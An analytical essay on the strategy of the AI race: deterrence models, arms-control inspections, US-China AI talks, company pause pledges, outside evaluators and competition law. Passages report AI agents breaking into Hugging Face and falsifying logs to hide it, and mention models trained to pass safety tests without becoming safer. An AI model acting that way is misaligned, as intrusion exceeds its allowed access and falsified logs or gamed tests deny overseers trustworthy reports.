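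With the game's numbers, the rival attacks if it thinks subjugation is more than 30 per cent likely. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 75 per cent chance that the United States will gain one, which makes a combined chance of 60 per cent. The rival will then wait as long as it thinks the United States is no more than 50 per cent likely to use the advantage against it. If it were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, that limit would fall to 30 per cent. If it put each of the first two chances at 50 per cent, the combined chance would be only 25 per cent, and it would wait even if it were certain that the United States would use the advantage against it. Convincing a rival that its nuclear weapons will keep working could therefore help as much as a promise not to exploit a lead.

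This reply is weaker if the rival fears subjugation much more than war. If S is 100 instead of 10, the rival attacks once the chance of subjugation exceeds 3 per cent. With the same 60 per cent chance of an American advantage, it would refrain from attacking only if it believed the United States was at least 95 per cent likely to show restraint.

A promise may not have to last for ever if the rival expects to catch up. Suppose S is 10 again, the American advantage is certain, and a restrained government has a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming aggressive. The chance that it has become aggressive is 27 per cent after three years and 34 per cent after four. A rival that expected to catch up within three years would wait, while one that expected to need four would attack.

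The uncertainty that makes a rival easier to reassure may disappear as AI improves and the leader pulls ahead. RAND's study of AGI rivals therefore recommends preparing arrangements that link what each state gets after AGI to how it behaves beforehand, while the states can still detect and punish cheating. For example, the United States could place chips abroad while other countries still have the power to make it keep them there.

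## Agreements between states to limit AI development

A treaty that slowed AI development would reduce the need for promises about how the winner would use its lead. But each side would have to keep to the treaty without seeing most of what happened in the other's laboratories, and each might hope to win the race by cheating.

### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

Suppose a state gains G if it breaks the limit without detection and loses C if its rival catches it. If the rival catches a breach with probability d, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dC on average. Cheating does not pay if this amount is negative, which means that

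d > G/(G + C)

If a state gains G from an undetected breach and loses C when it is caught, and both are 2, its rival has to catch more than 50 per cent of breaches to deter it. If G is 10 and C is still 2, the rival has to catch more than 83 per cent. Raising C to 10 as well brings the threshold back to 50 per cent, so a harsher penalty can make up for weaker inspection.

The threat of retaliation weakens if one successful breach could give the cheater a decisive advantage, because the rival might then be unable to punish it. Suppose inspectors detect 90 per cent of breaches, but detect a third of those too late for anyone to punish the cheater, so only 60 per cent of breaches are punished. Let G be the cheater's gain from an unpunished breach and C its loss from a punished one, both compared with complying. If C is 2, the threat deters cheating only when G is below 3. If inspectors detected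 the full 90 per cent in time, it would deter cheating for any G below 18.

Faster research also gives inspectors less time to find secret projects. If they have a one in three chance of finding a project each year, they will find 87 per cent of projects that last five years, but only 56 per cent of those that last two. When C is 2, an 87 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter a state that would gain 10 from a secret project, but a 56 per cent chance is not.

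Vaynman and Volpe similarly conclude in their chapter for Perry World House that an agreement can hold only if no state can keep a secret lead for long and such a lead would not bring a large advantage that the state could use quickly. They assume that the first state to reach AGI would not be able to eliminate its rivals. They acknowledge that if this assumption is wrong, the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any state to sign.

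Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could hold even if superintelligence brought a decisive military advantage. In a trust dilemma, a state whose rival holds back does worse by racing than by also holding back, so a well-informed state needs no penalty to deter it. Inspections would instead reassure each state that the other was not racing. They might matter most in the treaty's early years, because trust would grow as each side saw the other comply.

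Reassurance can require inspections that would catch most cheats. In Katzke and Futerman's example of how a race could start, the United States has to be more than 90 per cent confident of China's restraint before it will hold back. Suppose it starts out 70 per cent confident, and an inspection that would catch half of all cheats finds nothing wrong. American confidence then rises only to 82 per cent. To push it above 90 per cent, the inspection must catch about three quarters of cheats, or nearly nine tenths if the United States starts out only 50 per cent confident.

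Researchers also disagree about how harsh the penalty should be. Katzke and Futerman quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think such threats would be largely unnecessary once leaders understood that a race could lead to war anyway. Their argument requires leaders on both sides to see the danger. A government that thinks racing is safe has a positive G, and only a likely penalty will stop it.

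### When inspection reveals too much

States spend huge sums on their armed forces and could save much of that money by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom reach such agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020), as summarised by Katzke and Futerman, argues that this is because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they threaten the inspected state's security. For example, an inspector checking that an army lacks one kind of weapon may learn which other kinds it has. If no inspection meets both conditions, states may prefer to pay for an arms race.

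Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 1 to each side before subtracting the value of the secrets that inspections expose. A light inspection catches 55 per cent of breaches and exposes secrets worth 0.3. A thorough one catches 85 per cent and exposes secrets worth 1.5. Let C, the loss from being caught, be 2. If G, the gain from an undetected breach, is also 2, the light inspection is enough to deter cheating, and each side gains 0.7 from the deal. If G is 10, only the thorough inspection deters cheating, but it exposes secrets worth more than the deal, so the two sides race.

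Vaynman and Volpe argue that the severity of this trade-off depends on two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors have to look more closely when the two are similar. The second is how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors who examine a widely used technology also learn about the other activities that rely on it.

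Nuclear technology suits arms control because it needs specialised plants that are easy to recognise, and inspectors who visit a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI lacks both advantages. The software that runs a delivery drone can help to guide an attack drone, and armies and businesses use AI in much of what they do. To check an advanced model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to be useful would expose too many military and commercial secrets. They reject proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections.

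### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe think limits on AI itself will fail, so they propose making its military uses easier to recognise. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept their launchers above ground and designed them to carry heavy loads. These changes made missiles much easier to tell from launchers, though neither country made them to help inspectors.

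Under the proposal, a small group of leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and set common standards for military AI. The standards might require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on dedicated chips or isolated networks, and produce reasoning that people can follow. Members would refuse to supply military AI to countries that did not adopt the standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has worked similarly and kept India from buying sensitive nuclear technology until 2008.

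Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial motives to bring companies into an agreement. Governments buy a lot of AI and can insist that their suppliers comply. Fear of exclusion also helps, as it did when the American chemical industry faced possible losses of $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. They think a club limited to the United States and China would be too small because other countries and private companies also matter.

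The cartel is meant to make secret military programmes harder to hide, so that states could later agree to limit particular weapons. It would not itself slow AI development. It also might not expose secret programmes, because a state could cheat by leaving the watermark off a military system and presenting it as civilian. Inspectors would then have to look inside the system, which the proposal aims to avoid. The cartel also offers little protection if the main danger comes from a commercial model that becomes extremely capable, since such a model could comply with every rule for civilian AI.

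### Monitoring only the largest projects

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control is unlikely to work for AI in general, but they think a treaty on superintelligence could escape the dead zone. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, so outsiders could tell it apart from most civilian AI. No economy yet depends on superintelligence, so inspectors looking for it would learn little about ordinary business. A government could also protect its military secrets by keeping military AI out of the inspected data centres.

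They add that states would tolerate more exposure to avoid a very dangerous race. In the example above, if the deal were worth 4 to each side instead of 1, both would accept the thorough inspection and still gain 2.5.

The argument is strongest if superintelligence requires a separate project that looks different from commercial work. But companies already build very large data centres to train and run commercial models. If superintelligence emerges through gradual improvements to those models, as Mazarr expects, inspectors will have no separate project to find, so they will have to judge how capable a commercial model has become, which would again risk exposing trade secrets. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms let them use far fewer chips.

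A treaty could combine several checks, so that a state would have to evade all of them to cheat. Some rely on methods that governments and companies already use, while others are only proposals.

| What inspectors want to know | Possible check | What it could miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellites and other intelligence | Training spread across many smaller sites | States already monitor large construction projects |
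| Who has advanced chips | Export licences and sales records | Smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad | Licences exist, but buyers evade them |
| What the chips are doing | Monitoring devices built into the chips | Chips without the devices, and tampering | Proposed |
| What a model can do | Outside auditors | Models that the developer hides | Companies allow short tests, but treaty inspections are a proposal |
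| Whether anyone is cheating | Whistleblowers | Projects with few or loyal staff | Possible now, but unpredictable |

Satellites offer the best balance between monitoring an agreement and protecting each state's secrets, because they reveal only what a rival can already see. But they cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing, so a limit on the size of data centres would be much easier to check than a limit on what developers may train there.

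Export controls have shown how hard it is to track computing power. Raffaele Huang and Liza Lin reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2025 that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American restrictions on chips. Inspectors who counted only the chips inside China would miss the computing these companies do abroad. A treaty would need the cooperation of countries that host data centres for foreign customers, or at least their records.

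Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. That is plausible for a cap on large data centres, but a limit on algorithms or on what models can do also faces serious technical obstacles. Chip-based checks might reveal a violation without exposing everything else, but they do not yet exist in a form that rival governments could trust.

### Trading technology for restraint

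Another kind of agreement would let one country continue developing AI. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two countries that can invest in AI research, one of which is ahead. Research produces discoveries at random intervals and can cause accidents that harm both countries. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The first country to develop it gains a permanent benefit, and the other suffers a permanent loss.

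The two countries can agree to a pact instead of racing. The country that is behind stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the other country an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either country breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

The leader benefits because it can be sure of winning, and the laggard benefits because it gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only one country experiments and it shares only discoveries it has already tested.

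The technology-sharing pact enforces itself because the laggard never falls further behind. It can resume the race at any time with the same chance of winning as before, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. If the leader paid in money instead, it would often pull further ahead each year until it no longer feared a race, and would then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would race while it still had a chance. A single large payment at the start would not help either, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology can succeed where payments fail if ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off.

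Whether the pact works depends on the size of the gap. In one case in the model, research costs a country 1 per period, the winner of the race gains 1 per period, and the loser loses 4. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a country that has it alone, or 0.45 to each if both have it. The gap then has the following effects:

| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
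| 1 discovery | Would rather race, because it might overtake | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would accept the pact | Would share | Pact |
| 3 or more discoveries | Would accept the pact | Would rather race than give up technology | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. It appears when ordinary discoveries are worth a moderate amount. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will stop racing with or without a pact. If they are worth a great deal, no gap will prevent a race.

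High stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If the harm from losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, no gap makes the pact possible in this case, because the leader fears a race too little to give up its discoveries.

The pact can also survive poor monitoring. Stafford and Trager let the laggard do secret research, and find that it sometimes gains nothing by cheating, for example when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very damaging. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but the pact may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

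The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the model's main historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built such weapons within about a decade objected to giving up the option for nothing, so the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. It is uncertain how much of this restraint is due to the treaty, because military alliances also discouraged countries from building weapons, and some research has found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek them.

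The treaty separated civilian technology from weapons, which is harder to do with AI. In the model, each discovery the leader shares brings the laggard closer to transformative AI. The pact is safe for the leader only because the leader stays ahead and the laggard stops its research. The laggard also has to accept that it will eventually lose. The model excludes the option of attacking the leader to avoid that loss, so a pact that prevents a race might still leave the laggard with a reason to start a preventive war. And since the leader never has to slow down, the pact would reduce the danger of accidents without giving safety researchers a fixed amount of extra time.

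### The talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The dialogue was to meet by November. The two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

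The China specialist Paul Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents to them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

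The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the day of the meeting, the details of the incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The leaders discussed AI, but it is unclear whether officials held the formal session due by November.

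Bessent announced after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This is broader than the November 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included the new commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither side has explained how it would check whether the other was complying, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer is making a decision or merely approving a machine's recommendation.

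None of these arrangements limits how fast either country develops AI or how much computing power it uses. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said both he and Xi want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Three days before the leaders met, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

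A pact like Stafford and Trager's would require the opposite policy, because the United States would have to share some of its technology. The gap between the two countries may also be too small for such a pact. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. In the model, a laggard in that position may prefer to race. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now.

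The incident channel could help with only one of Fearon's three explanations for failed bargaining, private information. If an AI agent from one country disabled a hospital in the other, the victim would have to judge whether it was an accident or an attack. A quick warning could prevent mistaken retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the warning would be much more convincing if it came with records the victim could check. Such records may reveal secrets, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The records may also be wrong. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

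Sharing test methods might do more for a future deal than the channel. In the earlier example of a profitable race, no bargain existed when both sides thought racing was safe. If joint work on testing convinced both governments that racing was dangerous, it could create a bargaining range where neither now sees one.

The channel does nothing to solve the commitment problem, because it includes no inspections of AI projects and no penalty for racing. It also does not divide anything the two countries are competing for, so it would not help if they came to see leadership in AI as indivisible. A government that feared falling behind could use the channel to report an accident, but it would have no assurance about what its rival was building or how the rival would use a lead.

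## Agreements between AI companies to slow down

No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could sign a contract that an American judge would enforce. Anarchy therefore doesn't explain why companies in the same country fail to agree.

A contract could in principle remove the temptation to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma from Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, each side gets 6 if both hold back, 5 if both accelerate, 7 if it accelerates alone and 3 if it holds back alone. Suppose two companies agree that a company that accelerates owes the other 3. Accelerating alone is then worth 4, and holding back alone is worth 6. If both accelerate, the debts cancel and each still gets 5. Each company now does better by holding back, whether or not the other accelerates.

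The contract helps even if breaches are hard to prove. If a company could prove its rival's breach only half the time, the expected payment would be 1.5. Accelerating against a cautious rival would then be worth 5.5, less than the 6 a company would get from holding back. But each company would accelerate if it expected the other to.

This solution has two weaknesses. A court might be unable to collect the money if the cheater had gained overwhelming power. The agreement may also break competition law, in which case a judge would not enforce it and would punish the companies for making it.

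### Investors, staff and new entrants

A company's promise to slow down doesn't bind the people who work there. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a competitor, and researchers who dislike a slowdown could do the same. An agreement among today's leading developers also doesn't bind a company that enters the market next year.

Directors also owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists these duties among the risks of a slowdown agreement. The media scholar Dave Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who buy shares on that basis may object if the company gives up part of that market.

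Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks caution can also help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage than the race models assume. But this is his own account of Anthropic's recruiting, and a safety practice that attracts staff is much easier to copy than a delay of several months.

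### Promises to stop

The most generous promise came from OpenAI, whose 2018 charter said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

A company would keep such a promise willingly if it feared disaster enough, like the side in the earlier illustration that would rather give a careful rival the entire stake than race for it. Otherwise it would want something in return, and the charter offers nothing.

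OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI for its promise to apply. Experts' forecasts of AGI differ by decades, so OpenAI could nearly always find a reason to say that no rival was close enough. It would therefore face little beyond criticism if it broke the promise.

The clause was still online in June 2026, and OpenAI has not obviously withdrawn the promise. But by that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, had published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less focused on a future AGI. According to a comparison republished by index.vn, the new principles don't mention stepping aside for a rival.

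OpenAI's restructuring agreements may restrain it more. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that they require OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions. They also let the nonprofit that oversees the company remove its directors. These terms would matter if the nonprofit's board wanted to slow down and the company did not.

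Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

An unconditional promise to pause is a weak bargaining tool, because rivals benefit from it without doing anything in return. But Anthropic's new condition doesn't give rivals a reason to slow down either. A competitor that slows down may leave Anthropic with enough of a lead to pause, but Anthropic is free to continue if the competitor catches up.

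A promise to pause if others pause would be a better basis for a deal. A Lawfare article quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Two companies could both make this promise sincerely and still keep racing, because neither can see what the other is doing and neither wants to stop first.

### Letting outsiders in

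Amodei tried to address this problem on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
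3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. This step would let companies check each other's promises if they later agreed to slow down, but it doesn't slow development itself.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised to match Anthropic's move.

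METR has already published an unwelcome finding, concluding on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The finding shows that Anthropic had not yet slowed down after Amodei's essay, and that an outsider with enough access could find this out. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, since Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown.

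METR's study began before the evaluator programme and was separate from it. Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. Companies thus face the same trade-off as states in arms control.

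The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what evaluators can see and publish. Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

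The letter matters more as evidence of what staff believe than as a commitment, since it binds neither the companies nor the signatories. A company can hide its own view of the danger from rivals, but it has less control over what a thousand employees say publicly. Staff could also help enforce a future agreement by reporting breaches or refusing to do work that would violate it.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The accord does not limit the pace of development. It also includes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes.

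AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had such controls, that the accord commits the companies to less than they had publicly demanded, and that it set no deadlines. The White House and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies hire auditors, but they may not be able to tell whether the audits are good.

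| Commitment | Does it depend on rivals? | Can outsiders check it? | What would breaking it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | Yes, a safer rival must be close to AGI | Hardly, because OpenAI judges its rivals | Criticism |
| Anthropic's February 2026 policy | Yes, Anthropic must have a significant lead | Partly, by estimating the lead | Criticism, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy |
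| Anthropic's outside evaluators | No | Yes, though Anthropic can redact reports | Embarrassment if it withdrew their access |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators | Altman was matching Anthropic, but set no formal condition | Partly | Embarrassment, though OpenAI can define access narrowly |
| White House accord | No | Partly, through auditors the companies choose | Criticism, including from the president |

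None of these commitments would impose a fixed penalty on a company for racing. The accord involves the most companies but does not call for a slowdown. Each company that promised to stop decides for itself whether the conditions of its promise apply.

### Pauses without a bargain

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back development in 2026, but neither has done so under an agreement with a rival. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the training in which its models learn by trial and error. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, says the pause lasted two weeks. A company has reason to pause after such an attack even if its rivals carry on, because another attack could bring lawsuits, new regulation or worse.

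Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

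Rivals could treat the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic takes the danger seriously. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if investors reward a short delay, even a company that doesn't care about safety might announce one.

The delay also did not depend on what Google did. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it had not promised to wait. A rival that keeps working during a voluntary pause hasn't cheated, so we can learn little from the pause about whether either company would keep an agreement.

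Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too, although Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment.

### What competition law allows

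In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including many deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight warns that opponents could describe a slowdown agreement as a restriction on output or innovation.

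A claim that competition itself is dangerous may not be a good defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a defence could not rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers would have a stronger case if they could show that an agreement enabled a safer product or joint research that none could manage alone.

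Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development", and makes them void. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to slow AI would also limit technical development, though it would be meant to reduce harm, whereas the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier.

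The same article allows an exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical or economic progress, and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also restrict competition no more than necessary and leave a substantial part of it in place. A temporary pause in training one dangerous type of model might qualify if the companies still competed on price and on improving their existing models. An open-ended agreement by every leading developer to stop improving its models would be much harder to defend.

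Legal uncertainty can discourage a deal that a court would eventually allow. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agreement to hold back is worth 1 more to each company than racing. If losing a competition case would lower a company's payoff by 10, a 10 per cent chance of losing cancels the gain. When the added risk of catastrophe is 3 instead of 1, the agreement remains worthwhile until the chance of losing the case reaches 30 per cent.

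### Whether companies need an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need one for the safety talks they were already holding. The two positions are compatible if the talks don't cover how fast each company develops AI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* says the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down.

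American competition authorities have made a similar distinction. In 2014, they said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats in most cases. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement is a useful model for sharing warnings, but does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. An exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but it would also leave that question unsettled.

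A wider exemption could let companies agree to slow down, but they might abuse it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned companies. An equal slowdown would help whoever was already ahead. Companies that stopped competing on new models could also spend less on research while charging customers the same.

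The authorities also have a private information problem, because a cartel would say that it was acting for safety too. They could ask for terms that a cartel would dislike, such as requiring the companies to keep competing on price, open the agreement to new entrants and let an outsider decide when a pause ends.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes a possible trigger for a slowdown. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, which pause too. In one version, a single auditor tests every company's models. This would give the companies a common signal to pause without having to share their research with one another. The scheme would depend heavily on the tests, because a company could avoid a pause by training its models to pass them without making the models any safer.

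The Department of Justice could also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. An earlier article in Lawfare recommends guidance stating that good-faith safety research will be judged under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reduce companies' legal risk without giving them blanket permission, though a private plaintiff could still sue.

### Government as the enforcer

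A law could slow every company in a country at once, including new entrants. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of a private agreement. American courts generally let rivals lobby together for such a law even if it would reduce competition.

The United States has shown that it can delay AI models. In 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). These measures restricted who could use finished models. A limit on training inside a company would be harder to enforce, because officials would have to know that the training was taking place.

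Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law:

- mandatory risk assessments, including for models that companies use only internally
- independent testing and audits
- evaluators with the access of employees
- a waiting period before a new model can help to build its successor
- powers to block training or use if capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards

AI executives disagree about who should make such decisions. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the regulators that three of them wanted. Amodei favoured a federal agency that could block releases, like the Federal Aviation Administration. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. Amodei's agency could act against a company's wishes from the start, whereas Hassabis's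 body would begin with voluntary reviews.

Liability could restrain companies without an agency setting the pace of development. If courts made a reckless developer pay for enough of the harm it risked, the developer would do better to hold back when its rivals did too. But if a disaster's damages exceeded the company's assets, no court could collect the full amount. A White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and the FTC has opened an investigation into several developers.

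It is uncertain whether Congress will pass anything stronger. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have supported legislation, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coldly. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers volunteer their models for government vetting. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that he had postponed an earlier signing because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

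Trump has also cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei uses a version of this argument against a full pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes slowing American companies somewhat while tightening controls on exports to China, so that the companies can take more care without losing their lead.

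The argument has some force, because a national law cannot bind foreign companies. Amodei estimates that American models are in most cases no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose American developers train two new generations a year, and a required wait delays each one by a full 60 to 90 days. They would lose four to six months a year, so a six-month lead would disappear in twelve to eighteen months if Chinese developers kept their pace. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. Stricter export controls might also slow China down, but they could make Chinese leaders more afraid of falling behind and less willing to negotiate.

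How much this should count against regulation depends on how dangerous racing is, since a greater danger justifies tolerating more outside competition. Two officials could agree on how close China is and still disagree about whether to regulate. A company that profits from racing has a reason to emphasise the foreign threat even if it privately expects to stay ahead, so governments need their own estimates of the gap. The threat also gives governments little reason to reject rules that cause almost no delay, such as a requirement to use outside evaluators, which would make a later slowdown easier to enforce.
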